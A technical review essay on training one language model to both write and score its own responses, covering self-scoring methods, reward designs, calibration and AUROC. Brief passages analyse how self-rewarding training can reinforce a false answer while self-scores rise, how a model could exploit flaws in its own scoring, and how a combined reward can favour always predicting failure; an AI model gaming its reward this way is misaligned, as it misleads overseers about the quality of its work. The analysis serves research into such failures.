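The case for using one model to write and judge responses rests partly on saving computation and partly on three claims about training. The first is that learning each task helps the model with the other. The second is that training on both tasks doesn't make the model worse at either. The third is that a discriminator that shares the generator's weights improves as the generator does, while a separate one stays the same.

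LaMDA's results can't test these claims, and most of the later evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers.

### What judging and writing teach each other

In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess their own answers. Each full training text contains reasoning, an answer, a special marker, a written assessment of the answer, and the reward the model expects to receive. In use, the system stops the model at the marker, so the assessment takes no compute but also provides no score for ranking candidates. Any benefit has to appear in the answers, so the method is a fairly direct test of whether learning to judge answers helps a model write them.

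The training combines three losses. One applies to the reasoning and the answer. Another applies only to the assessment and the expected reward, with the answer masked as in LaMDA's tagged examples. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the texts for this part, and the researchers kept those in which it had judged its own answer correctly, even if the answer was wrong. The third loss comes from reinforcement learning: the model writes eight complete texts for each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A text earns one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and up to one for consistency:

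R(consistency) = 1 − |expected reward − actual reward|.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 60.1% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 64.9% |
| The same, with assessments that earn no consistency reward | 65.9% |
| Full method without the consistency reward | 66.1% |
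| Full method without GPT-4.1's assessments | 67.0% |
| Full method | 67.9% |

The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by three points. Removing GPT-4.1's assessments lowered the score by less than one point, so imitation of a stronger model explains little of the gain. The results on other tests were less clear. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, one model gained 3.2 points over a baseline trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and the other two hardly changed. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning about general knowledge, the average gain was 4.6 points, but the test had only about 230 questions, so the standard error of a single model's score is almost 3 points.

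Fei and colleagues report how often the answers were right on these tests, but not how often the assessments were. During training, the consistency reward settled at about 0.9. But by the end, the models answered about 90% of the training questions correctly, so a model that always predicted success would have earned about the same reward. Training a model to assess its answers may therefore improve the answers without making the assessments accurate.

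URPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether writing helps judging. Its single model acts as both "player" and "referee", and it trains on three kinds of data:

- For mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the model's answers.
- For preference data, the model reads a question with several existing responses and writes a score for each. It earns a reward for ranking them as people, or in some cases other AI systems, had done.
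- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight responses, reads them all in one prompt, and scores them. These scores become the rewards for the responses.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of responses:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

Four responses form six pairs. If the model judges five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, it earns (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. For the first 100 training steps, the model trains only on the problems and the preference data, so that it has some skill at judging responses before its own scores count.

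Lu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on different mixes of data. They also trained a separate reward model on the preference data and used it to guide an otherwise similar player. In the table, judging is the score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better response. Instruction-following is the score on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4o, and mathematics is an average over six tests. A dash marks an unreported result.

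| Training data | Judging | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and problems | 85.2 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| Preferences and instructions | 84.7 | 43.1 | 28.6 |
| Problems and instructions | 62.4 | – | – |
| All three in equal parts | – | 44.8 | 35.7 |
| Separate reward model and player | 83.6 | 42.2 | 32.7 |

The judging score of 85.2 and the instruction-following score of 44.8 that Lu and colleagues report together in their summary come from two different models. The better judge never trained on its own scores and followed instructions poorly. Only the model trained on preferences and instructions beat the separate pair on both measures, but it was four points worse at mathematics.

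Lu and colleagues credit practice at reasoning with improving the model's judgment, but leaving all the problems out of the training mix lowered the model's score by only half a point. Leaving out the preference data lowered it far more, to 62.4. The model scored 57.2 before any training, so practice at solving problems and following instructions taught it little about judging.

### Keeping the tasks from interfering

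Training on ratings can harm a generator. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and added the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a verdict token after each solution. The model's reasoning became markedly worse, and the loss on the verdicts fell extremely slowly. They attribute both effects to the size of the change in probability, since a model that has just finished a solution gives any verdict token a probability near zero and the loss pushes the right one toward 1.

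LaMDA's format may cause less interference than the one Yang and colleagues used, because it places an attribute tag before the rating token to signal that a rating comes next. Yang and colleagues' format did not include such a tag.

Their own method, LaSeR, requires a much smaller change. It derives a score from the probability of one token that the model normally never uses. Let x be the problem, y the finished solution and z the token that follows it. Suppose reinforcement learning gives a reward r(z) of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for any other token. Suppose also that a KL-divergence penalty of strength β keeps the model's probabilities p close to their original values p₀. The derivation has four steps.

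1. The probabilities that best balance the reward against the penalty are p(z | x, y) = p₀(z | x, y) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z, where Z makes them add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(z) = β ln[p(z | x, y) / p₀(z | x, y)] + β ln Z.
3. Z is the sum of p₀ × exp(r/β) over all tokens. Tokens with no reward contribute their original probabilities, which add up to almost 1. The right verdict contributes p₀ × exp(1/β). For an unused token, p₀ is about e⁻²³, or one in ten billion. With β = 0.1, its contribution is e⁻²³ × e¹⁰ = e⁻¹³, about two in a million. So Z is very close to 1, and ln Z is close to 0.
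4. The original probability of the unused token hardly varies from one solution to another, so a constant c can replace ln p₀.

Let z* be the unused token that stands for "correct". The reward for this verdict is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model's score for the solution is

s = β × (ln p(z* | x, y) − c).

With β = 0.1 and c = −23, the score is 0 when ln p is −23, 0.8 when it is −15, and 1 when it is −13. The system counts a solution as right if its score is above 0.5.

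The third step depends on which token is used. An ordinary word such as "Yes" can have an original probability approaching e⁻⁹. Its contribution to Z would then approach e⁻⁹ × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.7, and Z could be as high as 3.7 instead of 1.

Training adds the squared error of the score to the loss from reinforcement learning:

L = L(reinforcement) + α(s − v)²,

where v is 1 if a program finds the solution correct and 0 if not, and α is 0.1. Even when the model is sure that a solution is right, the unused token has a probability of only about two in a million, so the model's ordinary writing should barely change. A smaller β requires a larger change. At 0.05, the target probability would be e⁻³, or 5%, and Yang and colleagues found that values much below 0.1 can harm reasoning.

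They also give right and wrong solutions equal total weight in the squared error, so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. As a result, the score isn't the probability that a solution is right. If 75% of the solutions in a batch are right, the error is lowest when a solution with a 75% chance of being right gets a score of 0.5.

The table compares LaSeR with the same reinforcement learning without the score. Reasoning is average accuracy on up to five sets of mathematics problems. Self-scoring is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at judging its own correct solutions and its accuracy at judging its own incorrect ones.

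| Model | Reasoning, without the score | Reasoning, LaSeR | Self-scoring, without the score | Self-scoring, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3 billion parameters | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

Reasoning didn't get worse and may have improved slightly, which supports the claim that the two tasks can share weights without harm. The large gains in self-scoring are less impressive than they look, because the models without the score weren't trained in verification. Yang and colleagues only prompted them to check their solutions.

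The comparison with separate reward models is more informative. On solutions by the Qwen2.5 model, LaSeR's score of 79.6 beat the better of two reward models of the same size (77.4) and nearly matched one with 72 billion parameters (80.0). But LaSeR had trained on solutions by the same model it scored, while the others had learned from different data. A separate copy of the model, trained on the same solutions and labels, might do just as well. Yang and colleagues didn't test one, so their results show that sharing weights can take little extra compute, but not that it makes the scores more accurate.

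Generating and scoring can still interfere with each other. LaSeR reads its score just after the end marker, which requires processing one extra token. Yang and colleagues considered avoiding this by reading the score one position earlier, where the model is about to write the end marker. In a few cases during training, the model then wrote the otherwise unused token that LaSeR uses for scoring and kept generating.

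### When the response's own probability is the score

A system can share even more by doing without a rating token. Its score is then the amount by which training has made the whole response likelier:

r(x, y) = β ln[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)].

Researchers call a model with this kind of score an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model instead uses a classifier head at the end of the response. Yang and colleagues decided against using the implicit score in LaSeR because the score's size grows with response length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer.

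*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identified another weakness. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs of better and worse responses, starting from the same language models. In one experiment, the better responses expressed agreement with a statement and the worse ones disagreement, with only four versions of each. Both kinds of model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time.

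Such a low score means that training reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. Raising the probability of one word takes probability away from other words that could replace it. If training makes "agree" more likely, "concur" may become less likely, and a response that uses "concur" then gets a lower reward even though it means the same thing. An explicit reward model instead scores hidden states, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

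The gap was smaller on real data. After training on general chat, explicit models ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly and implicit models ranked 65% correctly. On reworded or translated responses, the figures were 67% and 60%, but on mathematics and code the implicit models did better, with 72% against 62%.

These results don't necessarily count against using one model for both roles, even though an implicit reward model changes its writing whenever it changes its scores. Razin and colleagues tested whether this link explains the results by training a 1-billion-parameter model to tell Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, from failed routes. Correct routes are much easier to check than to find. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, but it couldn't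 write a single correct route.

They also proved that this can happen in general. An implicit model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin of δ without raising its total probability of a right answer by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7, so a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a right answer could learn to rank every right answer above every wrong one while that chance stayed below three in a billion.

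So the weakness seems to come from scoring the exact wording, not from using one model to both generate and score responses. Razin and colleagues also found that models that give their score as the probability of "Yes" after a question behave like explicit reward models. This is a reason to score with a rating token, as in LaMDA, rather than with the probability of the response itself.

### Whether the scorer keeps pace

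Lu and colleagues argue that a generator can improve beyond what a frozen reward model can score well, because it learns to write responses that the reward model was never trained to assess. In URPO, each update also changes the model that scores the responses.

URPO scored higher than the player with a frozen reward model, by 2.6 points on instruction-following and 3 points on mathematics. With a Llama model, it led by 5.3 points on instruction-following and 1 point on mathematics. With Qwen3, it led by 2.5 points on instruction-following and was level on mathematics. But URPO's player also learned directly from the preference data, which the other player wasn't trained on, so the advantage may come from that extra training rather than from a judge that keeps changing. Developers can also retrain a separate reward model from time to time, but Lu and colleagues didn't include this option.

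Shared weights also don't guarantee that both skills improve, as Chen and colleagues' results showed. Yang and colleagues tested three baselines that had no training in verification. In one, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score from 44.0 to 45.0, but the score for checking its own solutions fell from 43.3 to 38.8. Both scores rose in the other two. A judge will probably keep pace with the generator only if developers keep training it to judge, whether or not the two share weights.

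### When the self-score becomes the reward

In self-rewarding training, a model generates responses, scores them, and is trained to produce more like those it scored highly. This goes further than LaMDA's filtering of public dialogue, but it is circular because the same weights produce both the response and the reward.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise gives a plausible false answer. It scores the right answer 0.6 and the false one 0.8. Under the formula in the first step of LaSeR's derivation, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the false answer by exp((0.8 − 0.6)/0.1) ≈ 7.4. The model would then give the false answer 65% of the time, and after a second round with the same scores, 93% of the time. Its average self-score would rise from 0.64 to 0.73 and then 0.79, so the training would appear to be working.

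More rounds of training can't correct the error, because nothing in the loop contains the right answer. An outside label can correct it, either by replacing the self-score as the reward or by training the model to score the false answer lower.

LaSeR uses a program to label every solution as right or wrong, and these labels both train the self-score and provide 90% of the reward signal. After a warm-up period, the self-score provides the other 10%. Yang and colleagues include the self-score because rule-based programs sometimes misjudge answers in unusual formats.

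Even this small share can matter, because the method compares each solution only with the others for the same problem. If all eight are wrong, the program gives them equal rewards, so only the self-scores differ and training would favour the solution that the model rates highest. Yang and colleagues ignore the self-scores when they are nearly equal, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

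When Yang and colleagues moved from mathematics to general questions, they needed a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to check the answers. Self-scoring reached only 65–70 during training, and adding the scores to the reward made the model worse, so they left them out. They suggest that the model reasoned less well about these subjects and that the checker's mistakes made the labels unreliable.

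URPO has no labels for its open-ended instructions, so it relies on the model's scoring skill carrying over from preference data. Training includes these data throughout. Lu and colleagues argue that without them, a model could learn to exploit flaws in its own scoring.

### Why self-rewarding training runs out of signal

Self-rewarding training can also stall. In its usual form, the model scores several of its responses to a prompt, and training then makes the best one likelier and the worst one less likely. The standard method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO). Its gradient, which determines how the weights change, is

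−β × (1 − σ(m)) × [∇ ln p(chosen) − ∇ ln p(rejected)],

where m measures how much training has already shifted the model toward the chosen response, and σ(m) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If the two responses are nearly the same, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel, and the model learns almost nothing.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for four rounds. The difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's worst responses improved along with its best, and its responses became less varied.

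To fix this, they take the chosen and rejected responses from different stages of training. The rejected response usually comes from the original model. To find a better chosen response, they first train a temporary model one step ahead and have it write responses too. The Llama model trained this way won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training with about the same amount of computation.

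The narrowing gap is weak evidence against shared weights. Both responses come from the same generator, so a separate judge would also find them increasingly alike. Wang and colleagues' remedy doesn't make the judge more accurate. The current model still scores every response and can still prefer a false answer to a true one. Human ratings and GPT-4o helped teach it to judge before the first round, but training uses no outside labels after that.

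### How far a model gets on its own labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much outside labels add. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which people do which. They trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In one condition, the model judged its own solutions, and in the other, a program supplied the correct labels.

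To make the self-judgments more reliable, the researchers had the model judge each solution several times and kept the solution only if a large enough share of the verdicts agreed. The table shows the accuracy of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| The same, with revised solutions | 42.2% |
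| Three rounds | 44.1% |
| Easier puzzles first, then harder ones | 44.8% |
| Correct labels | 53.3% |

The model's own verdicts were useful, but more elaborate ways of using them added little. After one round of self-labelled training, a second self-labelled round raised accuracy to at most 43.3%, while a second round with correct labels raised it to 53.2%. The relative difference was largest on the hardest puzzles, those with six to eight people, where the model solved 30% after training with correct labels and about 20% after training with its own.

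Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% after one round of training on its own verdicts. A model with 12 billion parameters, which revised its solutions after its own feedback, reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. Outside labels may therefore add little when a model can already recognise most of its mistakes.

These puzzles suit self-verification unusually well, because a solver can test a proposed solution against each statement. A chatbot has no such procedure for deciding whether a remark is interesting or advice is safe. Qi and colleagues found only modest gains, and in some cases a loss, on more varied reasoning problems.

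### Sharing some of the weights or none of the reward

Developers can keep one set of weights but reward answering and judging separately. Fei and colleagues' method instead adds the two rewards and applies the total to the whole text, which is why separating them might help.

If a model can't tell which of its attempts succeed, the combined reward gives it no incentive to improve its answers while its chance of success is below 50%. Suppose that chance is 30%. The model's best policy is to predict failure every time, and it then receives an average of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.7 for consistency, a total of 1. If its chance of success rises to 50%, it receives 0.5 for each, and the total is still 1. A model that always answered wrongly and predicted failure would also receive 1. The method trains on correct solutions as well, which should limit this problem.

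In OpenAI's work on confessions, from December 2025, the model answers first and then reports on its own answer. The report earns a separate reward for honesty, which doesn't change the reward for the answer. In the example, a rise from 30% to 50% would therefore increase the answer's reward by the full 0.2, and admitting a failure wouldn't reduce the model's reward. But this design also needs a reliable check, from outside the report, of whether the report is honest.

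A scorer can also reuse the generator's computation without being trained jointly with it, as in IntroLM. Anthropic's 2025 work on reused representations does this with classifiers that read a larger model's hidden states. Such a classifier takes little compute to run because the hidden states already exist. But fine-tuning the generator changes its hidden states, so developers then need to test the classifier again and perhaps retrain it.

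## How well self-scores separate good responses from bad ones

A chatbot that ranks its own responses to pick the best one needs to score good responses higher than bad ones, which AUROC measures. If it also filters responses with a fixed threshold or adds several scores together, its scores need to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the responses with a score of 0.9 are good. Once developers set a threshold, users are affected by how many bad responses pass it and how many good ones it removes.

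### Good ranking with bad probabilities, and the reverse

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one good and one bad response in which the good one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If three good responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the good response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Halving all five scores leaves AUROC at 0.83, even though 0.9 becomes 0.45. Scores can also be calibrated without separating good responses from bad ones. In LaMDA's safety data, 86% of the responses were safe, so a discriminator that gave every response a safety score of 0.86 would be perfectly calibrated on those data. Its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing, because every comparison would be a tie.

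To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of good responses. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of good responses in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of responses in the bin and N the total. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − v)², where p is the score and v is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. A model that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

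A score can do well on AUROC and calibration and still be useless for choosing a response. Suppose a model writes ten responses to an easy message, nine of them good, and ten to a hard message, one of them good. It scores every response to the easy message 0.9 and every response to the hard one 0.1. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.90. But the candidates for each message all have the same score, so the system would have to pick at random. For a system like LaMDA, the relevant AUROC is the one computed among candidates for the same message.

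Calibration can also affect which candidate wins. In the earlier worked example, response B beat response D by 3.85 to 3.70. Suppose the model were less confident, and each sensibleness score moved halfway toward 0.5. B's would fall from 0.90 to 0.70, and D's from 0.70 to 0.60. The AUROC for sensibleness wouldn't change, but because LaMDA adds this score to two others, D would now win by 3.40 to 3.25.

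### What a filter lets through

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 candidates, 120 of them unsafe. It catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (both rates are invented).

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (120) | 96 | 24 |
| Safe (880) | 44 | 836 |

The filter passes 860 of the 1,000 candidates, of which 24 (2.8%) are unsafe, down from 12% before filtering. It flags the other 140, of which 96 (69%) are unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were unsafe, a filter with the same error rates would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 safe ones, so only 14% of the responses it removed would be unsafe.

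Calibration can fail for the same reason. Suppose a discriminator is calibrated on data where 12% of responses are unsafe, and it gives a response a 50% chance of being unsafe. Where only 1% of responses are unsafe, a response with the same score would have only about a 7% chance of being unsafe, unless the score already reflected the lower risk based on the conversation. LaMDA's safety labels came partly from conversations meant to provoke it, so its scores might overstate the risk in ordinary ones.

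*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the base-rate problem in real models. Five models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers, and models then judged 500 of the answers without seeing the key. With a simple prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91% of the right answers, but only 13% of the answers it accepted were right. These percentages correspond to Claude accepting 59 of the 65 right answers and 386 of the 435 wrong ones. Since 13% of all 500 answers were right, an answer Claude accepted was barely more likely to be right than one picked at random.

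The most precise method required two models to approve an answer through several rounds of checks. This raised the share of accepted answers that were right to 40%, but it also rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% that rejecting all 500 answers would have achieved.

Nie and colleagues built these checks for 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Models' answers to 144 of the questions passed, and human reviewers examined 91 of those. They confirmed a correct answer to 10, or 11%. On the exam questions, 31% of the answers that passed a check of the same design, using OpenAI's o3 model, were correct. The check may have worked equally well on the unsolved questions. If its error rates were the same as on the exam, 11% of the passing answers would be correct if about 4% of all the answers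 were.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an influential early test of self-scores with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then gave it the question again with its own answer as the "proposed answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the self-score P(True) and compute it from the probability of "(A) True". It works like LaMDA's rating token, except that they hadn't trained the models on ratings.

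P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so they corrected the scores' values more than their ranking. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. A smaller model's mistakes may also be more obvious. Self-scoring improved when the model saw five of its answers to the question before judging one of them, though this helped less with code and mathematics than with short answers.

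Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chatbot trained with human feedback was badly overconfident on three tests, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on all three. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. It never changes which of two such scores is higher, so AUROC stays the same. Adjustments of this kind therefore can't fix a discriminator that ranks responses wrongly.

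### Newer tests of verdict tokens

These results date from 2022, but researchers still use the same kind of score. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (June 2026) compared it with three scores based on the likelihood of the answer. They used two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one with only pre-training and one fine-tuned for chat, and sampled 100 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. To get a self-score, they asked the model for a verdict and divided the probability of a tick by the probability of a cross.

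Among responses to the same question, the self-score had the highest AUROC for both models. Length-adjusted likelihood, which is close to what Meena and pre-trained LaMDA used to rank responses, was weak for the pre-trained model and almost useless for the chat model. This supports LaMDA's switch from likelihood to ratings, at least for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also tried inserting filler before the verdict, either a row of dots or a countdown from 50 to 1, to give the model more computation without written reasoning. AUROC hardly changed. But on difficult problems, the accuracy of the top-scoring solution differed between versions of the prompt by about nine points for the pre-trained model and about three for the chat model. Comparing only AUROC would have missed this difference, because AUROC counts every pair of solutions equally and a system that returns one response depends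 on which solution ranks first.

### How language and wording change the score

A self-score also depends on the prompt used to get it. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (October 2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the instruction to judge it. They tested ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The models wrote about a million answers and scored each one six times, once with the instruction in each language.

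The table shows average results on three sets of 960 questions. LSQA covers topics tied to particular cultures, MMMLU is a multilingual version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and TriviaQA covers general trivia.

| Test | Right answers | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 51% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MMMLU | 52% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | 32% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

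The models ranked their answers fairly well on two of the three tests, but their probabilities were very inaccurate on all three. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.5 would have produced a better Brier score on each test, though it would have made ranking impossible.

The model has already written its answer when it reads the instruction, so the instruction's language can't affect whether the answer is right. But the language changed the average ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by up to 0.02. Individual scores could change much more. One correct French answer scored 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. A filter with a fixed threshold could pass or drop the same response depending on the language of an instruction the user never sees.

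When the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA, but calibration didn't improve. Yeom and colleagues tested only prompted scores. A rating token learned in training always follows the same tag, which removes one source of variation, but a model trained on English ratings could still score other languages differently.

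### Whether a model endorses what it writes

A model's judgment can contradict its own answer. In an example from Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, then called "7+8=15" false. They define generator-validator consistency as the share of cases in which a model's judgment agrees with what it wrote, using "validator" for the model in its judging role.

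A model that approved everything would get a perfect score on a simple version of this test. To prevent this, Li and colleagues randomly asked for either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer in some tasks, and the model then had to judge the first kind correct and the second kind incorrect. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer out of two options in random order. Guessing gives 50% in both designs. In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. All three models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

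Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca only on the cases where its outputs had agreed with each other, without using any correct labels, and repeated this for three rounds. The table shows the results for four of their six tasks, before training and after the third round.

| Task | Consistency | Accuracy of judgments | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 63% → 97% | 74% → 83% | 67% → 73% |
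| Changing one number in a sum to reach a new total | 71% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 44% → 48% |
| Trivia | 80% → 96% | 65% → 70% | 66% → 68% |
| Replies to harmful questions | 52% → 83% | 86% → 97% | 75% → 84% |

Consistency rose much more than accuracy in every task. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on arithmetic rose from 83% to 97%, while the accuracy of the judgments fell from 87% to 83%. On the task of changing a sum, consistency rose from 82% to 97%, while the share of right answers fell from 63% to 48%.

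### Why agreement is not accuracy

A useful discriminator has to reject the generator's wrong answers, so a model that consistently approves its own answers may still be a poor judge of them. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first approves all of its answers, so it is perfectly consistent but filters out none of its mistakes. The second approves 65 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones. It approves only 71% of its answers, but 92% of those it approves are right.

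Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measure agreement over many possible answers, including ones the model would rarely write. For each answer A, they compare two log-odds:

generator: ln[p(A) / (1 − p(A))]

validator: ln[p(Yes) / p(No)]

Here p(A) is the probability of the answer's first token after the question, and p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities of those verdicts when the model is asked whether A is right. Consistency is the correlation, across all questions and answers, between the score based on p(A) and the score based on p(Yes) and p(No). For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it was 0.76 on a task about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, partly because both scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among right answers alone, it was 0.55. On trivia, where the data contained only right answers, it was 0.19. Consistency also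 varied with the wording of the prompts, from 0.54 to 0.78 on the category task across four pairs of prompts.

RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gives the answer in w a clearly higher probability, and trains the validator to put them in the same order:

L = −ln σ(β[ln p(Yes | w) − ln p(Yes | l)]),

where σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1 and β sets how strongly it counts. The method raised the correlation by about 32 points on average across models and tasks, but accuracy sometimes suffered. On the category task, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 while the validator's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.94.

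On trivia, the correlation for Gemma rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model got worse at both validating and generating. The validator accepted 40% of the right answers, down from 64%. The generator's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.53 to 0.10, where 1 means the right answer is always its first choice and 0.5 means it is always the second. Generator accuracy changed little in the Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues trained, so the generator's decline isn't inevitable.

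If the validator's scores always followed the generator's probabilities, ranking candidates by score would give the same order as ranking them by likelihood, so the scores would not help a system choose among them. Meena ranked candidates by likelihood, and LaMDA's discriminator was meant to improve on that rule.

### Strong answerers and strong judges

Nie and colleagues found that models that answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam better generally also judge answers better, but there were exceptions. With a simple prompt, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. They also report that o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of other models' answers correctly, which they take as evidence that checking is easier than answering.

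Those two percentages are hard to compare, because a judge can be right about most answers to a very difficult exam just by rejecting most of them. In another reversal, which used a three-stage check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 73% of answers correctly and o3-mini 34%, although o3-mini was better at answering. But Claude accepted only 16% of the right answers, while o3-mini accepted 94%. Of the answers Claude accepted, 20% were right, compared with 16% for o3-mini. Much of the gap in accuracy therefore comes from how strict each model was, and much less from how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

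These judges return a yes or no verdict, with no threshold to adjust. Making them stricter by running each check more times didn't reliably help. With o3, going from three runs of each check to five lowered both the share of accepted answers that were right and the share of right answers accepted. A rating token has the advantage of providing a probability, so developers can first compare two discriminators by AUROC and then choose a threshold for each.

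### From facts to sensibleness and safety

The same tests can be applied to LaMDA's attributes, because AUROC, calibration and the base-rate arithmetic need only scores and labels, whatever the labels mean. The results are less certain to carry over. Cheng and colleagues caution that self-verification is easier in mathematics, where answers can be checked, than it would be in open-ended tasks.

Kadavath and colleagues provide some evidence on how well scores transfer between tasks. They trained a model on trivia to predict, before answering, whether it would be right. The AUROC of these predictions was 0.86 on trivia, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing code and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on the other three tasks too raised their figures to 0.99, 0.88 and 0.85. The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On arithmetic, the Brier score (lower is better)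 was 0.19 after training on trivia alone and 0.04 after training on all the tasks. A discriminator trained to recognise false answers may therefore need separate labels to recognise dull or unsafe responses.

The labels also limit what a test can show. If a fifth of the responses labelled safe were really unsafe, a fifth of those labelled unsafe were really safe, and the mistakes were random, a perfect discriminator would have a measured AUROC of only 0.80. Even factual labels can be wrong. Yeom and colleagues found that an automated judge marked 66% of a sample of multiple-choice answers as right, while human reviewers marked 38% as right. Using the judge's labels would have shrunk the measured gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions from 20 points to 4. Raters disagree much more about safety than about facts, and for sensibleness and interestingness, the only standard is often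 what most raters would say.

Li and colleagues' task on harmful questions is closer to LaMDA's safety filter. Alpaca wrote either a harmless or a harmful reply on request, then judged whether the reply was harmful. Its judgments were 86% accurate before the consistency training and 97% after. But a reply written to be harmful is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary reply that happens to be slightly harmful, and accuracy doesn't measure how many harmful replies a filter would let through at a given threshold.

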